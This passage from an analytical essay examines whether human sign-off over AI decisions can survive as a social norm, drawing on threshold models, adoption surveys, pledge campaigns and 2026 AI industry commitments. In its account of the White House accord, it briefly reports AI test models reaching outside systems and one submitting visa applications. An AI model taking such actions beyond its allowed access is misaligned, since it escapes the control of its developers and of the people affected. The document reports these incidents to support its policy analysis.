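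The appraisal rules may matter more for human authority than the bans did, although they too are about use. Suppose the benefits agency rewards officers for the share of AI drafts they accept. An officer who approves 98 of 100 drafts without reading them would score better than a colleague who reads them all and corrects 15. Counting how often officers open a draft would reward use without penalising disagreement. A hiring rule like Shopify's could also discourage careful reading, but more slowly. If the agency refused to replace officers who left until managers proved that software couldn't do the work, the remaining officers would each have more files and less time to read each one.

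## Does believing that AI adoption is inevitable weaken the norm?

An appraisal rule can push officers to rely on software whatever their colleagues do, but beliefs about colleagues can have the same effect without any rule. In Bicchieri's account, an officer gives up sign-off when she believes that enough others have, so she could give it up because she overestimates how many have done so. Claims that AI is unstoppable may add to the pressure, although they concern the future rather than what colleagues do now, and seldom distinguish using AI from letting it decide.

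### When colleagues mistake 15 for 40

Suppose 15 of the 100 officers let the software send out refusals unsigned, but everyone believes that 40 do. The table shows how this mistake affects two offices with different (invented) thresholds.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers already delegating | 15 | 15 |
| Officers who would delegate once 35 others did | 30 | 12 |
| Officers who would wait for 60 others, or never delegate | 55 | 73 |
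| Number delegating while everyone believes it is 40 | 45 | 27 |
| Number delegating after everyone learns the true count | 45 | 15 |

In Office A, the mistaken belief becomes true because officers act on it. By the time anyone publishes an accurate count, 45 officers are delegating, which is enough for the 30 who switched to continue. In Office B, the accurate count is 27, which is too low to keep the 12 newcomers delegating, so they go back to signing. If someone had corrected the mistake before anybody acted on it, both offices would have stayed at 15.

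An officer who hears a prediction that unsigned refusals are inevitable learns nothing about how many colleagues send them today. In the restraint model, with a gain from delegating (*g*) of 2 and full disapproval (*s*) of 10, she would lose 8.5 through disapproval if 15% had delegated. That is more than she would gain, so switching now would leave her worse off even if she were certain that everybody would switch next year.

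But she might stop reproaching the colleagues who do. Reproaching someone loses goodwill, and she may not want to lose it over a norm she expects to disappear. If enough officers thought like this for *s* to fall below about 2.4, an officer would immediately be better off delegating, even with 85 officers still signing. Belief in inevitability could therefore weaken enforcement before it changed what most people did. This follows from the model, and nobody appears to have tested it.

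### Do people overestimate how much others use AI?

The studies that people most often cite as evidence of overestimation did not measure it. In *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use of AI-mediated communication tools* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, British Journal of Psychology, 2024), participants saw examples of software that rewrites messages or alters a speaker's voice or face. In August 2021, 477 British participants rated how likely they and others were to use such tools on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 2.80 for themselves and 3.73 for others. A year later, 765 Americans rated either themselves or others on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 40 for themselves and 71 for others.

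*Fears about AI-mediated communication* (2023), a preprint of the same two studies, concluded that people overestimate others' use of the tools. But the researchers didn't measure anyone's actual use, and they collected their data before ChatGPT came out. The published version says only that people expect others to use the tools more than they would themselves.

Another result matters more for norms. The Americans' expectations of their own use closely followed what they considered acceptable, but their expectations of others followed it less than half as strongly. An officer who thought this way about delegation would expect her colleagues to delegate whether or not she considered it right.

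Other surveys come closer to a test, because they compare estimates with what users report. Coursera, which sells online courses, polled 1,000 UK students and 501 academics, as Times Higher Education reports in *Students 'not using AI as much as academics think'* (2024). *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) asked students at an elite college about their peers. Silicon Canals reports on a McKinsey survey that asked executives how many staff used AI for at least 30% of their daily work. Two large experiments asked firms about similar firms or competitors. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries, and *The Innovation Race*, by Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), surveyed about 3,000 in Italy.

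| Who estimated | What they estimated | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| UK academics | Share of students' work done with AI | 19 points too high |
| College students | Peers who regularly use AI for schoolwork | 4 points too high |
| Executives | Staff who use AI heavily | 9 points too low |
| EU firms | Similar firms in their country that had invested in AI | 14 points too low |
| Italian firms | Competitors that had adopted advanced technologies | 25 points too low |

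People evidently don't overestimate AI use in general. The academics may be less wrong than they appear, since students have reasons to under-report. A reader commenting on the Times Higher Education article pointed out that in another survey, only 1% of taxpayers admitted to lying on their tax returns. Visibility may explain part of the pattern. Students see chatbots open on one another's laptops, whereas a firm can't see what software its rivals use. Readers can't see how someone wrote an email either, and according to the University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, they tend to assume that a human wrote it.

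The evidence closest to delegation comes from a survey commissioned by Multiverse, which sells AI training. ITPro's *Most executives have no idea how many employees are actually using AI* reports that 23% of chief executives believed employees were already delegating entire tasks to AI, while 8% of employees said they were. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because if 8% of a large company's employees delegate entire tasks, its chief executive is right to believe that employees do so. Delegating a task also isn't the same as giving AI the final say, because someone may check the result.

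### What people do when they learn that others use AI

Parents will pay more for AI if they think other families have it. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription worth $60. Each parent named four prices, one each for if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. To encourage honest answers, the researchers gave a few randomly chosen parents either the subscription or money, depending on the price they had named for the case closest to the actual share.

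The average price rose by more than 60% between the lowest and highest cases, an increase of $1.83 for every 10 percentage points. A parent who overestimated use by 25 points, as the officers did, would therefore offer about $4.60 too much.

Some parents also read that students with unrestricted access to AI had later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on reasoning skills, but offered about the same price as other parents. They were, however, more likely to favor a collective rule, with 57% preferring that no students used AI, compared with 44% of those who hadn't read about the risk. In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), one parent explained, "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers."

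In follow-up experiments, showing parents higher figures for other families' use did not improve their opinion of the product or reduce their support for a ban, which suggests they did not take that use as a sign that AI works well. Stronger warnings lowered the price parents offered, though it still rose with other families' use. About half the people who started the main experiment failed a question about how the payment worked and could not continue, so the results describe the more attentive half.

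Firms also respond to one another. Baumann and colleagues told half of the firms in their study how many similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in the three largest eurozone economies. These firms then planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.33% for the other firms. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic firms it expected to invest in AI, a firm raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no detectable effect, so a firm's reference network apparently includes only domestic firms, even within the EU's single market.

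The Italian experiment's results were less clear. Information about competitors raised the share of firms planning to adopt robotics by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on plans for AI. Cullen and colleagues can't rule out a modest effect on AI plans, and suggest that firms may be more cautious about a technology that many are still only trying out.

Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025) is valuable because it followed German firms over time, and firms don't always carry out their plans. Menkhoff gave firms information about AI's productivity gains and about adoption in their industry. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who received the information had a lot of authority over decisions. The information about productivity may explain much of this.

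News of a trend can influence people before most have joined it, because some conform early to a norm they expect to take hold. In one café, a message that people were starting to eat less meat doubled orders of meatless meals. Such effects are usually much smaller. *Unpacking dynamic norms*, a meta-analysis of research on environmental behaviour, found correlations of 0.03 to 0.10, so trend messages explained at most about 1% of the variation in what people did.

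These experiments all concern buying or using a product. A parent who pays for a chatbot has not agreed to let it mark exams, and a firm that invests in AI may still require a manager to approve all of the AI's output.

### "We can't stop the bus"

Claims that AI is inevitable come from company leaders, governments and people who worry about it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of AI progress in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." As Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer said that AI "will drive incredible change in our country", according to HRreview's *UK workers 'hide AI use and fear its social implications'*. Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that humans will lose influence, expect most restrictions on AI to be stopgaps.

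The people making these claims treat different things as settled. Amodei treats the technology as settled but leaves people to choose how they use it. Starmer's examples included faster planning applications, and an official could still approve every one.

Researchers can also write as if a change had already happened. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that the debate over whether AI can replace people in laboratory studies has been "overtaken by events", because growing numbers of people already hand over part of their judgement in everyday life. The paper defines delegation as adopting an AI system's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or thought. Yet it acknowledges that most of the studies it draws on measure intentions or reported use rather than what people do when a decision matters.

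The best argument for treating such claims as forecasts is that the pressures to adopt AI don't depend on anyone believing the claims. If an agency gains more from delegating to AI than it loses from disapproval, it will drop human sign-off even if no minister or chief executive predicts it. An agency that knew this in advance could set up audits and appeals, so suppressing an accurate forecast would do harm.

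Short-term forecasts of AI use have also improved. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with their use of AI six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. However, a firm's forecast of its own use is partly a statement of its plans. Accuracy over six months is also weak evidence for a claim with no deadline, and none of these figures measure who makes the final decision.

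The argument against calling AI adoption inevitable is that doing so hides a choice people could make together. Many of the parents would have preferred that no student use AI, but each could decide only for one child. Telling them that AI in schools is inevitable implies that a common rule is impossible. That leaves them to decide individually, which is when the fear of falling behind is strongest. The same applies to officers who would all keep signing if they could count on one another to do so.

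People who make these claims often gain if others believe them. Fortune (2026) describes a survey in which executives expected AI to raise American productivity by 2.3% over three years, while workers expected 0.9%. We can't tell from this who is right, since executives may know more about their firms' plans. But people who want more adoption do see beliefs about adoption as a way to increase it. Cullen and colleagues suggest that governments could speed up the spread of new technology by telling firms what their competitors are doing. They mean accurate figures, but exaggerated ones would presumably also work until someone checked them.

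### Telling a forecast from pressure

A forecast can be scored only if it includes a date and something to count. "AI will transform public services" has neither. One that could be scored is "By December 2028, most benefit refusals will go out without an officer's approval," which also can't be confused with a claim about how many officers use the software.

A forecast that comes true may have helped cause what it predicted. To test this, a ministry could tell only a random selection of offices that most officers will soon send refusals without signing them. The table gives three hypothetical results after a year.

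| Share delegating in offices that heard the prediction | Share delegating in the other offices | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 60% | The forecast was accurate and added little pressure |
| 60% | 15% | The prediction caused most of the change it predicted |
| 5% | 15% | The prediction provoked resistance |

In the middle row, someone who visited only the offices that heard the prediction would conclude that the ministry had predicted the future correctly. The experiment would also need offices that had little contact with one another, because otherwise the prediction would spread to all of them.

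Baumann and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison, although their firms received facts about the recent past, not a prediction. Firms given no information planned to spend 8.33% of their investment on AI, about four-fifths of the share planned by firms given information. Beliefs about rivals therefore accounted for a minority of the planned AI investment, but enough to matter.

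### When a prediction provokes resistance

People who expect machines to take over decisions may try to prevent it. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 British and American managers one of three two-minute videos. Managers who watched a summary of evidence that AI displaces workers were less willing to adopt or promote AI than those who watched a neutral video. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which means about two in three of them scored below the neutral group's average. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already believed in them.

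The response seems to depend on what people think they will lose. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), German tax advisers who learned how much of their work could be automated by software became 9.4 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt AI. They read about tasks, while Merritt's managers watched a video about lost jobs. Neither group heard that the change was inevitable, and the managers reported only their intentions, minutes after the video.

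Polls show unease about AI that campaigners could build on, but no public revolt against it. In the British survey that HRreview describes, more than half of over 1,500 workers thought AI threatened the social structure, and 63% said it was not a good substitute for human interaction. But *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants in an online study were optimistic about AI and rejected extreme negative views of it. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes evidence that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divisions, which politicians could exploit. None of these results measure support for human sign-off, and someone who likes chatbots may still want a person to decide on her benefits.

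Whether alarm leads to resistance probably depends on whether people can act together. The parents who read about AI's risks did not offer less for the subscription, but more of them wanted a ban. New York's parents could petition the mayor and city council, and they won a moratorium on AI use by younger students. If the 100 officers heard that unsigned refusals were coming and could only decide about their own caseloads, many might stop defending sign-off. If they heard the same prediction a week before a staff vote on making signatures compulsory, many might turn up to vote.

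## Can public pledges keep humans in charge?

Officers who would keep signing if they could count on one another might publicly pledge to do so. A public pledge lets others know what to expect of an officer, who loses some of her reputation if she breaks it. Officers can also make the pledge conditional, so that it binds nobody until enough of them have joined. Pledging at the same time may help too, much as the laboratory poll gave players a shared moment to switch colours.

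### A pledge among ten firms

Suppose ten lenders use AI to draft loan refusals. Having a person approve each refusal costs a lender 3 in staff time, but it makes customers trust the whole industry more, which is worth 1 to each of the ten. If all ten require approval, each is 7 better off than if none did. But a lender that drops approval saves 3 and loses only 1, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others.

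Now suppose each lender promises to require human approval only if a certain number of lenders sign. The table shows what happens if exactly that number sign.

| Signatures needed | Benefit to each signatory | Benefit to each lender that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | Nobody stays out |

If the pledge needs all ten signatures, each lender gets 7 if everyone signs and nothing otherwise, so it should sign. However, a single lender can then block the pledge by refusing. If six signatures are enough, the pledge can still take effect when four lenders refuse, but a lender that expects six others to sign gets 6 by staying out and only 4 by joining them.

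Once the pledge takes effect, signatories are again tempted to cheat, because one that secretly lets its software refuse loans without human approval gains 2. If it would lose 5 in reputation when exposed, it will keep its word only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. The lenders could also agree that one breach releases everyone from the pledge. A cheat would then risk losing the pledge's whole benefit, but a single breach, or even a false accusation, could end human approval at all ten firms at once.

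A pledge can also make a norm harder to tip. In the restraint model, disapproval shrinks as others delegate, but the embarrassment of breaking a promise might not. If the gain from delegating is 9, a fixed penalty of 3 for breaking a promise would raise the tipping point from 10% to 40%.

### The campaign against footbinding

The best-known argument for pledges draws on footbinding in China, where families bound young girls' feet to keep them small. Mackie (1996) argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that this was a convention of the marriage market. A family that disliked the practice still bound its daughter's feet because she might not otherwise find a good husband. The Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 and failed, despite threatening severe penalties.

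Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874, borrowing the idea of a pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The first promise made it harder for the daughters to marry, and the second created a supply of husbands for them. A Chinese society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

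Mackie distinguishes the smallest group that would benefit from pledging together from the tipping point of the whole marriage market. Suppose a town has 100 families. If 20 pledged to stop footbinding, they might be better off than when everyone bound feet, even with fewer possible partners for their children, but 45 might have to stop before stopping became the better choice for everyone else. The 20 would have a reason to recruit, because each new family would add possible partners. They would also have a reason to publicise the harm of footbinding, because families who came to value natural feet more would need fewer others to stop before they did too. If the group grew to 30 and its campaign lowered the tipping point below 30, the rest of the town would follow.

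According to Mackie, any temptation to break the pledge disappears once the group is large enough to benefit. But in Mackie's own diagram, binding remains the better choice for a single family until the market reaches its tipping point. Until then, something else must keep families to the pledge, such as the damage that breaking it would do to their honour.

Footbinding ended quickly in some places. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919, according to figures Mackie cites. But it is doubtful that pledges caused this. Bossen and Gates interviewed 1,800 elderly women for a 2017 book. They concluded that families bound girls' feet to make them sit still and do handwork, such as spinning, and stopped when factories made the work unprofitable. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018) also finds strong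 links between footbinding and the economy, and questions the use of the Chinese campaign as a model for ending other practices.

Mackie acknowledged in 1996 that Gates's respondents almost never recalled hearing propaganda against footbinding, but suggested that the societies had influenced villages indirectly. That is possible, though their 300,000 members were less than 0.1% of China's population. Pledges probably mattered most among the urban families who joined the societies, and the evidence that pledges ended footbinding in the countryside is weak.

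### Public declarations in Senegal

Mackie proposed using pledges against female genital cutting in Africa, and later learned that villagers in Senegal had come up with the idea independently. Women in Malicounda publicly renounced cutting in 1997 after taking classes run by the nonprofit Tostan. Nearby villages then held their own discussions and made pledges too. Thirteen communities jointly renounced cutting in 1998. Acting together mattered because families often married into neighbouring villages.

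Diop and Askew (2009) compared villages that had received Tostan's programme with similar villages that had not. Mothers in the programme villages reported a significant fall in cutting among daughters aged ten or under, while those in the comparison villages did not. This is encouraging, but mothers who had publicly renounced cutting had a reason to hide it if they continued. The programme also included lessons on health and human rights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the declarations from that of the lessons. Senegal banned cutting in 1999, which gave families another reason to stop, or to say they had.

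Berg and Denison (2012) found only eight controlled studies of programmes against female genital cutting, all methodologically weak. There is also reason to doubt that a whole village needs to act together. Using surveys of women in 13 West African countries, Bellemare, Novak and Steinmetz (2015) attributed 87% of the variation in support for cutting to differences between households and individuals. This fits the wide range of cutting rates in Sudan. A declaration may help families who want to stop but fear their neighbours' reaction, though it offers little to families who still believe in the practice.

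### Keeping a norm is a different task

The pledges against footbinding aimed to end a norm. If Mackie is right, they were needed only for a while, because a family gained nothing by binding its daughter's feet once most others had stopped. A pledge to keep human sign-off would have to last as long as delegating to AI saved money, and the temptation to delegate would grow as AI improved.

A firm that publicly pledges to keep human sign-off while all its competitors still have it loses nothing at first, unlike the first family to stop footbinding, which risked its daughter's marriage. But others also learn little from such a pledge, because they already expect the firm to keep sign-off. They would learn more if firms wrongly believed that their competitors were about to delegate sign-off to AI.

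The footbinding pledge also suggests a way to give firms a business reason to keep human sign-off. Firms could promise to keep human approval and to refuse unsigned decisions from their partners. Hospitals, for example, might refuse unsigned referrals. A firm that delegated approval to AI would then lose business as well as goodwill, and sign-off would become more like a convention.

### What governments and companies have promised about AI

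The main public commitments differ in how much they ask of the people who make them.

| Commitment | Who made it | What it says | Outside checks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, July 2018 | Over 160 organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals | Signatories will not help develop, make, trade or use weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | None | No treaty, and no systematic record of whether signatories complied |
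| US–Chinese statement, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | No public evidence that either country has delegated the decision |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Over 100,000 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | None | Companies continued to develop more capable AI |
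| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | Microsoft | Its models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules | None reported | Not yet used in training; a revised version is due to guide development from 2027 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI | Companies will set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and oversight by a board committee | Auditors hired by the companies | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

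The 2018 pledge and the nuclear statement are directly about who makes the final decision. Both allow AI to advise, so an army could use it to identify possible targets or detect a missile launch. The nuclear statement may be easier to keep, because a president gains little by letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But outsiders can't inspect a nuclear command system, and a president who must decide within minutes may have little choice but to trust the software.

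The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, organised the 2018 pledge and the later Statement on Superintelligence. The statement is a demand addressed to others, and signatories can't break it because they promise nothing about their own conduct. But people can see from it how many others want a ban.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct would limit what the company's AI models do, including when they act on a user's behalf. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and success at a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). People can overrule a model that accepts shutdown, but a customer could still let it refuse benefit claims without anyone's approval.

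### The White House accord

President Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during testing. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and to make sure the models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.

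The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The companies could therefore see that their rivals were signing too. But the accord did not depend on a minimum number of signatures. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

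The original text had no deadlines or penalties. In December, the companies accepted dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

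The dates make it easier to catch a company breaking its pledge. Anyone can check whether it has hired an auditor by New Year. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before an outsider had assessed whether its controls worked. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, who may hesitate to embarrass a client.

Government pressure could make the accord more than a promise. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force overseeing AI took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force then told companies to report such incidents. The accord also mentions possible future laws, although Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the reference vague.

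Even full compliance with the accord would do little to preserve human sign-off. The accord covers whether AI companies can control their models, and has no rule about which decisions their customers may hand over to those models. A benefits agency could use a model that had passed its audit to send out every refusal without a human signing off.

### Google's promise about weapons

In June 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. About 4,000 employees had signed a letter objecting to its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. They were about 5% of the workforce, but they persuaded the company to let the contract lapse and publish a set of principles.

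Google removed the promise on 4 February 2025, after less than seven years. In a post announcing the change, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Dropping the company's promise did not break that pledge, which covers only weapons that attack without human intervention.

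Google's old rule barred its AI from weapons, even as a tool. The new principles dropped that limit but promised "appropriate human oversight". As in New York's schools, a rule about use changed while a commitment to human authority remained. That commitment is weaker than it may seem, because Google can decide what counts as appropriate.

The episode shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when its interests change, even one its own staff fought for. The promise also bound only Google. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November, so by 2025 Google was giving up business its rivals could take.

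### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

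Anthropic replied that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who should have the final say over particular decisions. Few people would say that letting a driverless car decide when to brake means surrendering free will, even though a mistake could kill a pedestrian. Refusing a benefits claim is also a single task, but software that refuses thousands of claims without an official's sign-off has taken over much of an agency's authority. People who agree that AI should not govern society could still disagree about nearly every case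 between these two.

The dispute is some evidence that the norm is still strong among AI leaders, at least in public. Amodei rejected the accusation instead of defending the view attributed to some of his staff, and his rivals evidently saw an advantage in endorsing human authority. But their statements are poor evidence of what they believe or will do, and none of them promised to keep any particular decision under human control.

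### What a broken pledge teaches others

A broken pledge can speed up a norm's collapse by showing others how little they would lose by breaking it too. Suppose each of the ten lenders thinks it would lose either 1 or 5 in reputation from a public breach, with equal probability. The expected loss is 3, more than the gain of 2, so all ten keep their word. One reckless lender then breaks the pledge and loses only 1. The other nine learn that the loss is smaller than the gain, so they have reason to follow. If the reckless lender had lost 5, the others would have had more reason than before to keep the pledge.

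A public pledge to keep humans in charge makes the first breach more important, because others might have learned nothing from a quiet defection. People who want to preserve the norm therefore need to respond quickly to that breach. Vague promises avoid this danger only because nobody can tell when a company has broken them.

OpenAI was the first to retreat from its limits on military AI, followed by Meta and Google. This looks like such a cascade, but the companies were also responding to the same demand from the American government and the same rivalry with China, so they might all have changed course even without watching one another.

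### Can a committed minority defend the norm?

Google's employees show that a small group can win a promise from a company without being able to make it last. An AI company can also hold out, as Anthropic did early in 2026 when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) notes that the White House readily took a regulatory approach to the company despite its commitment to deregulation. The penalty fell on the firm that kept a limit, which may have discouraged others from doing the same.

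The more organisations gain by delegating, the larger the minority needed to defend human sign-off. In the restraint model, with a penalty of 10 for full disapproval and a gain of 2 from delegating, delegating never has a net benefit if more than 20% of organisations always keep sign-off and continue to disapprove of those that don't. With a gain of 6, the defenders would have to make up more than 60%, so a minority would not be enough.

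A small group of defenders can do more if others need its cooperation. In the benefits agency, 12 officers who always sign probably could not shame the other 88 into reading files. But if those 12 handled all the appeals and sent every unsigned refusal back to the officer responsible, switching on the unsigned setting would no longer save anyone much time.
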